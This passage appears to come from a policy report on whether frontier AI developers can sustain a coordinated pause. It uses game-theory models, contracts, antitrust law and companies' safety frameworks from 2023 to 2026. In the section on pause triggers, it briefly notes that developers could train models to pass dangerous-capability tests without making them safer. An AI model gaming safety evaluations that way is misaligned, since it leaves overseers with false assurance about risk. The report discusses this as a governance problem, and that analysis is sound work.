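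The first condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a hurried leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and an unhurried one has a 10 percent chance. The laggard thinks that if it pauses, the leader is as likely to slow down as to carry on. It values losing half as much as winning, and a disaster at nothing. The laggard should then pause only if its chance of winning by racing is below about 6 percent. As long as the lead in AI changes hands every few weeks, few serious competitors would put their chances that low. A company that expected to earn nothing as the loser wouldn't gain from pausing unless its leaders cared about surviving for other reasons. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, where the laggard kept some chance of winning, the leader paused and the laggard raced.

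The idea also depends on a short pause making a real difference to safety. If controlling advanced AI takes many years of work, or if capabilities jump suddenly, the leader may learn too little in the time it gains.

### The field in late 2026

How many companies a pause would need depends on which ones count as frontier developers. Gan uses three. Five American developers signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth signatory was the chipmaker Nvidia. By the price-fixing formula, even five equal companies could cooperate if they could detect a breach within months.

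The developers outside this group are not far behind. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published.

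A small percentage gap in score can take months to close. Open-weight models, for example, lag by an average of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or only 5 percent of the best models' score of about 161. The trend may also have turned. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

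These lags give a rough limit on how long the leaders could pause before outsiders caught up. The table gives the outsiders' speed relative to the frontier's speed before the pause.

| Outsiders' lag | Leaders stop, outsiders keep full speed | Leaders stop, outsiders at half speed | Leaders at half speed, outsiders at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
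| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If outsiders can move at only half the frontier's former speed without new models to copy, leaders who pace at half speed never lose their lead. This is another reason pacing is easier to sustain than a full stop.

These figures could change because both the leaders and the outsiders may have better models than they have released. Restarting also takes time, so the members would want to resume before outsiders caught up with them.

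Outsiders can weaken a pause long before they catch up. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms have less to lose from retaliation when entrants are likely to destroy the industry's profits anyway. In their model, an entrant appears in each later round with a fixed probability and wipes out that round's profit. For two firms, a probability of one half raises the required δ from 0.50 to 0.67, the same increase as adding a third firm. The same reasoning gives an increase from 0.80 to 0.89 for five firms. A company that expects cheap Chinese models to take its customers within a year therefore has less reason to keep to the pause today.

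### Whether China makes an American pause pointless

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should be accountable for what they create but stressed the need to stay ahead, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

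The models partly support this position. The shared danger depends on the most advanced developer, so if a Chinese company reached the frontier and kept going, the American companies would have given up their lead and would still face the danger. A follower can reach the frontier without inventing anything new. Osmonbekov reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that Chinese companies have been catching up by using their smaller supply of computing power more efficiently.

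On the other side, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead over China in AI computing power, about nine to one, matters much more than a few months of research. More computing power lets a country run more experiments, and it will matter more as AI takes over research and other work. A country that paces its frontier keeps its chips and can go on building data centers, so it could speed up again from a stronger position. The gap between individual companies is just as large. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

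Parrack considers several ways the American advantage could fail. Export controls might collapse, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it. China might also pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Even if the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, five American companies that divided it equally would each have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything China had. This smaller lead matters because each company has to decide whether to keep to the pause.

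The claim that China makes any pause futile is too strong, because Chinese developers are several months behind. A stop of three or four months would probably leave the American companies ahead, and pacing could last much longer if Chinese developers depend on American models and lack chips. The claim is much more convincing against a stop of two years. By then, even a developer that started 14 months behind and moved at 60 percent of the frontier's former speed would have caught up.

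A longer pause would need China's cooperation, or at least its restraint, and suspicion of American motives is an obstacle. Chinese experts told Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, that both sides of the American debate over slowing down wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. If Chinese officials agree, they may see a pause by American companies as a way to protect a lead, particularly if it comes with tighter controls on chips. Those controls would let the Americans pause for longer without China, but they could also make China less willing to join.

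## Agreements that change the incentives, and antitrust law

So far in this report, the main deterrent to breaking a pause has been the risk of restarting the race. Companies can add other penalties and rewards by contract, and the right contract can make pausing the better choice in a game where everyone would otherwise race. But the contract may be illegal, because competition law forbids many agreements among rivals to hold back.

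### Deposits and conditional promises

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a company earned 3 if both paused, 4 if it raced alone, 1 if both raced and 0 if it paused alone. Suppose each company first deposits 1.5 with a third party. If only one company breaks the pause, its deposit goes to the other. Otherwise both get their money back.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
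| **A races** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now earns more by pausing, whatever B does. Any deposit above 1 has this effect, because a company gains only 1 by racing. If auditors could prove only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed 2. The arrangement also gives each company a reason to accuse the other falsely, so the judge has to be independent.

A fixed deposit may be too small if the breach turns out to be very profitable. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), suggest tying penalties to revenue instead. In the earlier contest, where a cheat gained a three-month lead, a penalty that was certain to be imposed would have to take about 10 percent of the cheat's winnings to deter cheating if each month of lead had little effect on who won, and half if each month was almost decisive. It might be difficult to collect that much from a company that had just won the AI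 race.

Companies can also sign a contract that binds nobody until every rival has signed. This removes the risk of stopping alone and discourages free riding. In the earlier example of six companies, a company gained by leaving the full pause because the other five continued to go slowly. Under an all-or-nothing contract, a company that refuses to sign gets 17.5 from the full race instead of the 30 it would get by signing, so all six prefer to sign. But if one refused, the other five would again do better to go slowly without it, and a company that expects them to write a new contract may still refuse.

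In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Like any reassurance, this non-contractual offer can help in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs to be backed by a penalty.

Customers could impose that penalty by leaving a company that broke its word, but they already switch readily to whichever AI model is best, and a company that breaks a pause may soon have the best one. Investors could even discourage a pause by threatening to withdraw money from a company that joins it. Alaga and Schuett think companies could overcome this pressure if the leading developers all paused, since investors would have few good alternatives. That argument is weaker if a strong developer doesn't join the pause.

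### From a failed test to a shared pause

Any such contract has to specify when the pause begins and ends. Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, propose to tie both to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most capable models.
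2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

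By restricting some models already in use, the scheme goes further than an ordinary pause, which leaves existing products alone.

Under a shared trigger, a company loses much less by admitting that its model is dangerous, because its competitors pause too. In Li Gan's model of three racing companies, a company loses about 2.75 percent of its expected value if it delays for a month alone and 0.25 percent if all three delay together. But companies whose own models passed will probably want to resume first. If they do, the company that reported the problem falls behind, so the rule for resuming matters as much as the trigger.

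Developers can also manipulate the trigger. A developer can train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. A company that is behind might want a pause to catch up, and a leader might call one in bad faith to hold its rivals back. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would probably have to cooperate to raise a false alarm.

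They describe four versions of the scheme, which meet different conditions for stability:

| Version | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | A shared warning, if developers publish their test results | Assurance that rivals will stop, a fixed penalty, and monitoring beyond whistleblowers |
| Contract between developers | Mutual promises and penalties for breach | Independent monitoring, because the developers watch one another |
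| Shared auditor | One trigger for everyone, fast notice and some monitoring | A strong penalty, unless the contracts add one |
| Legal duty | Monitoring by a regulator, and fines that also reach unwilling developers | Any hold over developers abroad |

Even a contract with penalties may not stop a determined company, because courts often make a party pay for a breach but rarely force it to keep its promise. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off developers' computing power. This would work only against developers that rent chips from cloud providers.

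They think the shared auditor is the best combination of desirable and feasible, although they also think the law should eventually require pauses. In 2023 they knew of only one organization that could do the job, the evaluations team that later became METR. Four companies have since given METR access to their internal models, but nobody has given it the power to start or end a pause. A legal duty to pause would be the most reliable version, but the pause would no longer be voluntary.

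### Punishing broken promises instead of all risk-taking

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares sanctioning every company that takes risks with sanctioning only those that do so after promising not to.

In their game, two developers race toward a large prize over about 100 rounds. A careful developer gives up a little of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1, while a reckless one gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5. A reckless winner may suffer a disaster that destroys its gains. The game is evolutionary, which means developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something else at random, rather than calculate their best move.

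With these speeds, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33 percent, both developers do better by being reckless. Above 78 percent, careful development spreads on its own. Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway.

Han and colleagues then add sanctions that slow an offender down. If sanctions are easy to impose and fall on all reckless developers, they work in the middle range but also suppress risks worth taking in the low range. Voluntary commitments avoid this, because a developer that wants to take risks can decline to sign without being punished. In the middle range, refusing to sign brings no advantage, because signers are careful only toward other signers and race against everyone else. At a 60 percent chance of disaster, commitments lead to less recklessness than general sanctions at most strengths of punishment.

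The commitments work less well when punishment is inefficient. If a punisher must give up one unit of speed to slow a cheater by one unit, some developers sign and then cheat. An outside institution can punish cheaters instead, but halving its sanction weakens the results in the middle range.

The case for leaving honest non-signers alone is much weaker for frontier AI, because a catastrophe at one AI company could ruin them all, including those that signed. In this game, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. The game also gives developers a convenient way to slow a rival down, but real companies would need a contractual penalty or a supplier willing to withhold computing power.

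### Agreeing on release dates

Companies might find it easier to agree on when to release models than on how fast to develop them. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper from the University of Michigan, models two firms whose AI improves with development time, but at a diminishing rate. The firm that releases first takes a larger share of the market, set at 70 percent in the main example.

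A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, when its model has reached 91 percent of the highest possible quality. With a rival, each firm fears coming second and releases earlier, at 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent. If the firms can commit to a date, both can wait until 2.40. Society then does almost as well as under the ideal quality standard, which would delay release to 2.64. The difference depends on how much weight harm receives. If harm counted 20 times as much, the ideal date would be about 3.56.

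Qi finds that voluntary commitments work if rivals can see a breach and punish it, but that firms ignore commitments that are only talk. Commitments are easier to sustain when firms are patient and being first brings little advantage. However, the proof assumes that a firm cannot release early once it has committed, so it shows the value of a binding promise without explaining why a firm would keep it. A firm that released just before the agreed date would take 70 percent of the market instead of half. If firms face the same choice with each generation of models and a breach ends their cooperation, the paper's formulas imply that a discount factor of one half per generation is enough to sustain the commitment. If a generation lasted several months, ordinary impatience would not prevent firms from cooperating.

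Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes AI worse. A firm has to declare its model finished, freeze it and wait before releasing it. Qi argues that firms would declare earlier by the length of the wait, and so release less developed models on the same date as before. By the paper's figures, a wait of 0.19 would lower quality from 32 to 17 percent.

The equations don't support this. The wait postpones the income of the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't change when a firm would rather lead than follow. Firms would still freeze their models at 0.38 and release them later at the same quality. Qi acknowledges that quality would rise if firms could keep improving their models during the wait. Either way, a company can use the waiting time to build its next model, so an agreement that covers only release dates isn't a pause in development.

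### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, of the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could treat a pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

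The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

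Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause hold, but they are also the evidence that would prove an agreement in court, so the legally safest designs are the least stable. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make their promises independently, without discussing them, and could report dangerous capabilities without mentioning any plan to pause. This lowers the legal risk but gives each company less reason to believe that the others will stop.

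Safety may not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in a case about AI, because AI's worst dangers fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and separate suits by the states.

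That prospect alone can undermine a pause. In the earlier stag hunt, a company needed to think its rival was at least 50 percent likely to pause before pausing itself. If a joint pause also brought expected legal costs of 0.5, that threshold would rise to 67 percent. If the costs exceeded 1, the pause would no longer be stable, because a company would do better by racing while its rival paused.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes anticompetitive agreements void as well as illegal. If a pause fell under it, a company that broke the agreement might keep its deposit, leaving its rivals with only the threat of resuming the race. That threat seems safe from antitrust law, since racing is a form of competition.

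### The waiver, the lawsuit and the missing guidance

When Amodei called for an industrywide slowdown on September 12, 2026, he wrote that the government should mediate, "or at least enable", discussions between the companies. The government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant safety work that each company can do alone. A binding agreement on pace would be much harder to start without legal protection.

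Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites the July statement by AI employees as an early sign of coordination.

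The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." To win, they will have to show that the leaders agreed to something, and publicly endorsing a proposal is not obviously a promise to carry it out. The court does not appear to have ruled on this by early December 2026. Even an unsuccessful suit could make executives more careful about announcing that they would slow down if others did, which would take away an easy way to build trust.

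The government has shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Congress was more receptive, at least for a time. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes how senators tried earlier in the year to put a narrow exemption into the annual defense bill.

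Official guidance could help without a new law. The FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how competitors may collaborate. In July they were still revising their guidelines, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to create clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, as an earlier Lawfare article suggested.

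In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. A third objected that antitrust agencies lack the expertise, and perhaps the authority, to trade off competition against safety.

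A favorable letter would reassure the companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The guidance is therefore likely to help joint testing and shared warnings more than an agreement to stop development.

### Whether a safety pause is a cartel

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Game theory gives this criticism some support, because the conditions that make a pause easiest to sustain also sustain a price-fixing cartel: there are few companies, they can quickly detect cheating, and they can credibly threaten to compete again.

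Companies may also want to slow down together when there is no danger, as they do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model if research doesn't leak to competitors. So AI companies' desire to slow down together is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. One of the Chamber's experts warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

Supporters of a pause reply that a limit on research need not restrict prices or the sale of existing products, so companies could still compete for customers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, asked the agencies to treat standards and safety testing as a distinct kind of collaboration. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

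The separation can't be complete, because when a company delays a better model, its customers have to wait for it. But some features would make a safety agreement a poor cover for a cartel. A cartel wants its limits to last as long as they are profitable, but in Gan's model, companies under a common rule would want looser limits as safety research improved. An agreement that began with an outside auditor's finding and ended at a published safety threshold would therefore suit companies worried about danger better than companies trying to protect their profits. The auditor could also pass on test results without letting the companies discuss prices, customers or product plans.

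These safeguards fail if the companies control the thresholds, because the companies could set the danger threshold low enough to trigger frequent pauses and the safety threshold high enough to prolong them. An independent auditor or a public agency would have to set both, and the companies would lose much of the control that might make a voluntary agreement attractive to them.

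## How AI companies answered calls to pause, 2023 to early 2026

Between 2023 and early 2026, no outside auditor had the power to stop an AI company's work, and the companies had no binding agreement with one another. They could answer public calls to pause as they liked, and each wrote its own rules for when it would stop.

### The six-month pause that nobody joined

The most prominent appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though labs could keep their existing models in use. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors,"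 and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly.

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter, and the count later passed 31,000. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer on the early list, but nobody from OpenAI. The people who could have ordered a pause at the leading companies did not sign: Altman at OpenAI, Pichai at Google, Hassabis at DeepMind, Amodei at Anthropic, Zuckerberg at Meta and Satya Nadella at Microsoft.

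Pichai liked the spirit of the letter but said he didn't see how a pause would work. When an interviewer suggested he simply email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He thought an effective pause would need government involvement (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He agreed with parts of it and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release (fuller remarks in Business Insider). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time.

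Microsoft was less sympathetic. Its president, Brad Smith, said, "I don't see people pausing the research," and preferred that governments move faster (Capelouto, 2023, *Microsoft president*). Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, said he would rather see research accelerate and called the pause a "very ill-defined request," according to Business Insider. Meta's Yann LeCun argued against the pause in an online discussion that VentureBeat covered. That October, Amodei said he had some sympathy for people who wanted to stop building the technology, but their position didn't make much sense to him.

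These answers fit different games. The Future of Life Institute assumed a stag hunt. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the labs would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Pichai's answer is consistent with that. But a company whose leaders see little danger is in a prisoner's dilemma, where its rivals' promises give it no reason to stop. LeCun and Horvitz sounded closer to that position.

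Some company leaders did perceive danger, though. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority." Fortune (2023) noted that many of its leading signatories had not signed the earlier letter. The statement required nothing of the companies, so it shows at most that three leaders took the danger seriously and still did not stop, which is what the models predict when nobody expects rivals to follow.

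Musk's signature shows how little rivals can learn from a signed call to pause. He had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on March 9, two weeks before the letter's publication date, and he launched it publicly as xAI in July. Fortune (2023) reported him saying in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to go on record. He may well have been sincere, since he had worried about AI for years. But a newcomer that only wanted time to catch up would also have signed, so his rivals could not tell which motive he had.

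### Why the proposal was hard to keep

Even companies that wanted to pause would have had trouble with the institute's terms. It demanded verification but did not say who would do it, and suggested only that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computing power. At the time, nobody could inspect those runs on behalf of rival companies.

The end date was also a problem. The threat of renewed racing works when there is always a later round in which to carry it out. Suppose two companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree to pause for exactly six months and expect to race afterward. In the sixth month, each company gains 1 by racing early and loses nothing later, because the race was coming anyway. Both therefore expect the pause to fail that month, which removes the penalty for breaking it in the fifth month, and so on back to the first. A fixed end date doesn't cause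 this problem in a stag hunt, where no company wants to race while the others wait. The letter's "at least" allowed an extension, but there was no rule for deciding on one, so companies had to guess when the race would resume.

The limit also affected companies unequally. OpenAI already had GPT-4, while its competitors could keep training until they matched it. GPT-4 went on to lead Epoch AI's index for about a year, so a six-month pause might have erased a large part of OpenAI's lead. But if Altman was right that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, a public promise not to start for six months would have taken away only its freedom to change its mind. OpenAI could have made that promise conditional on Google doing the same, which would have tested whether Google's objection was really about its rivals.

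Some critics said a pause would only let others get ahead. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in the United States. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Chinese models have trailed by about six months or more for most of the period since, so Hinton's objection was stronger against a long pause than against the proposed one.

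The institute also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until they agreed on rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. That case is encouraging, but pausing was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI companies. Most of them worked at universities that relied on public grants, so their funders could enforce the rules, and no company stood to lose a market by waiting.

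### What companies did in the six months

No major AI company announced a pause. Whether any of them slowed down is a different matter, and much harder to establish. These are the main public developments between late March and late September 2023:

| Company | What it released or trained | Against the letter's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Released PaLM 2 in May and said that its successor, Gemini, was in training | Gemini probably exceeded it |
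| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 in July | Released model weaker than GPT-4 |
| Meta | Released the open-weight model Llama 2 in July | Released model weaker than GPT-4 |
| OpenAI | Updated GPT-4 and built products on it | No larger training run disclosed |
| Microsoft | Put OpenAI's models into more of its products | No rival to GPT-4 disclosed |
| xAI | Launched in July and began training its first model, Grok | First released model weaker than GPT-4 |

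Gemini is the clearest evidence of racing. When Google released it in December 2023, the company reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Google was therefore almost certainly doing the kind of training that the letter had asked companies to pause. The other releases would have been allowed, because the proposed limit covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

OpenAI is the best candidate for a company that held back. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports Altman saying that no GPT-5 training was under way. But almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, so half a year without a larger training run was normal for OpenAI and is weak evidence that it was responding to the letter. Altman also said that OpenAI was adding other things to GPT-4 that raised safety issues. A company can keep advancing without starting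 a new giant training run, and an outsider who counted only those runs would have missed this work.

The letter produced no visible halt, and at least one company kept training beyond the proposed limit. Some companies may have made small or private delays, but confirming this would require their plans from before the letter, which none of them published.

### Promises to stop after a failed test

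In September 2023, around when the proposed six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to stop development if its models became too dangerous for its precautions, rather than on a set date. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set.

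All four promises make a halt depend on the result of a test or risk assessment:

| Promise | What triggers a halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model reaches a capability level before the company has the safeguards for that level | The safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A model's risk is still "critical" after safeguards | The risk falls to "high" or lower |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model passes an early-warning test before protections are ready | Protections, or in some cases extra protocols, are in place |
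| Seoul, 2024 | Risks exceed the company's own limit and it can't reduce them | The company can bring the risks below its limit |

A conditional promise has advantages over a six-month stop. It requires no pause while models are safe, any pause ends when the problem is solved, and a company that doubts the danger can sign without agreeing that it exists. But these promises lacked the step that coordinates companies in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, where a failed test at one company also stops its rivals. A company with a bad result would have stopped alone, at its own expense, usually after a test it had run itself.

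A company gives up least by making such a promise when it is unlikely to reach the trigger. In Li Gan's model, a racing company that delays alone loses about 2.75 percent of its expected value per month, so it would lose roughly 15 percent in a six-month halt. If the company sees a 5 percent chance that it will have to halt, the promise reduces its expected value by less than 1 percent. At a 60 percent chance, the reduction is 9 percent. A company could therefore make the promise in good faith in 2023 and want to revise it in 2026 without having changed its view of AI's dangers.

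The promises changed some behavior. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, even though it wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later called the cost reasonable. But no major company is known to have stopped training before 2026 because of one of these policies. This fits the models of a voluntary pause fairly well, because a company loses far less by adding a filter to a product than by letting rivals pull ahead.

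Test results also turned out to be a poor trigger for a pause. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A rival that wanted to keep going could easily have taken the same results as permission. Even if every company had promised to stop at the same threshold, they might have disagreed about whether anyone had reached it.

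### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

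The clause is a weak deterrent, although it resembles the threat that holds a pause together in that one company's carelessness leads another to relax its precautions. A threat deters a rival only by making it worse off, and OpenAI may respond only if its response adds little danger. The rival might lose some business if OpenAI could release models sooner, but it would not face an all-out race. The same conditions also limit the damage if OpenAI is wrong about its rival, which a grim trigger would not do.

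Critics argue more convincingly that such clauses could lower safeguards across the industry if every company adopts them. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, every company starts at 8, and one drops to 3. If each of the others may go down to just above the least careful company, they can all end up near 4. The least careful developer would then have set the industry's standard without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not rise should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met, and each company that relaxes its safeguards may truthfully say that it contributed only a little to the risk.

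The framework is firmer at the highest level of danger. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, one sign of that level is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said that none of its models had reached a Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before any did. Its leadership makes the final decisions, which its safety advisers cannot block but its board can reverse. A rival could learn from the framework what OpenAI planned in 2025, but would have little assurance that the plan would still apply when a model reached the Critical level.

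### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its policy. The earlier version had required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls, according to Firstpost. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious precautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as PC Gamer reported.

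The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it comes to "no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction in risk.

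Neither provision covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where the pressure to race is greatest. Since the median leading model has held first place for only about seven weeks, a company could rarely show that it had a significant lead. The provision for a leader does follow the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the size of a team's lead limits how many precautions it can take without losing that lead.

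The provision about careful competitors addresses the worry in a stag hunt, because Anthropic would not have to stop alone. But if every company adopted it, each would have to be careful only if the others already were. The provision is therefore compatible with all of them being careful or none of them, as the repeated game was, and it doesn't specify who should move first. It is also less likely to apply when there are more competitors. If Anthropic has four, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four qualify is only 41 percent.

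Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The models only partly support this. In Gan's main example, one company's restraint made a catastrophe less likely. But Gan treats the companies as equally dangerous, whereas Anthropic assumes that it is safer than the companies that would overtake it. If that is true, losing its place at the frontier has a downside that Gan's model leaves out. If every company believes it is safer than its rivals, they all have a reason to keep going, which Tan's model includes as the "saviour premium".

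The company's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that the precautions it had once planned for later models might be impossible for any one company to take. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible." A pause until a company reached that level could have been very long.

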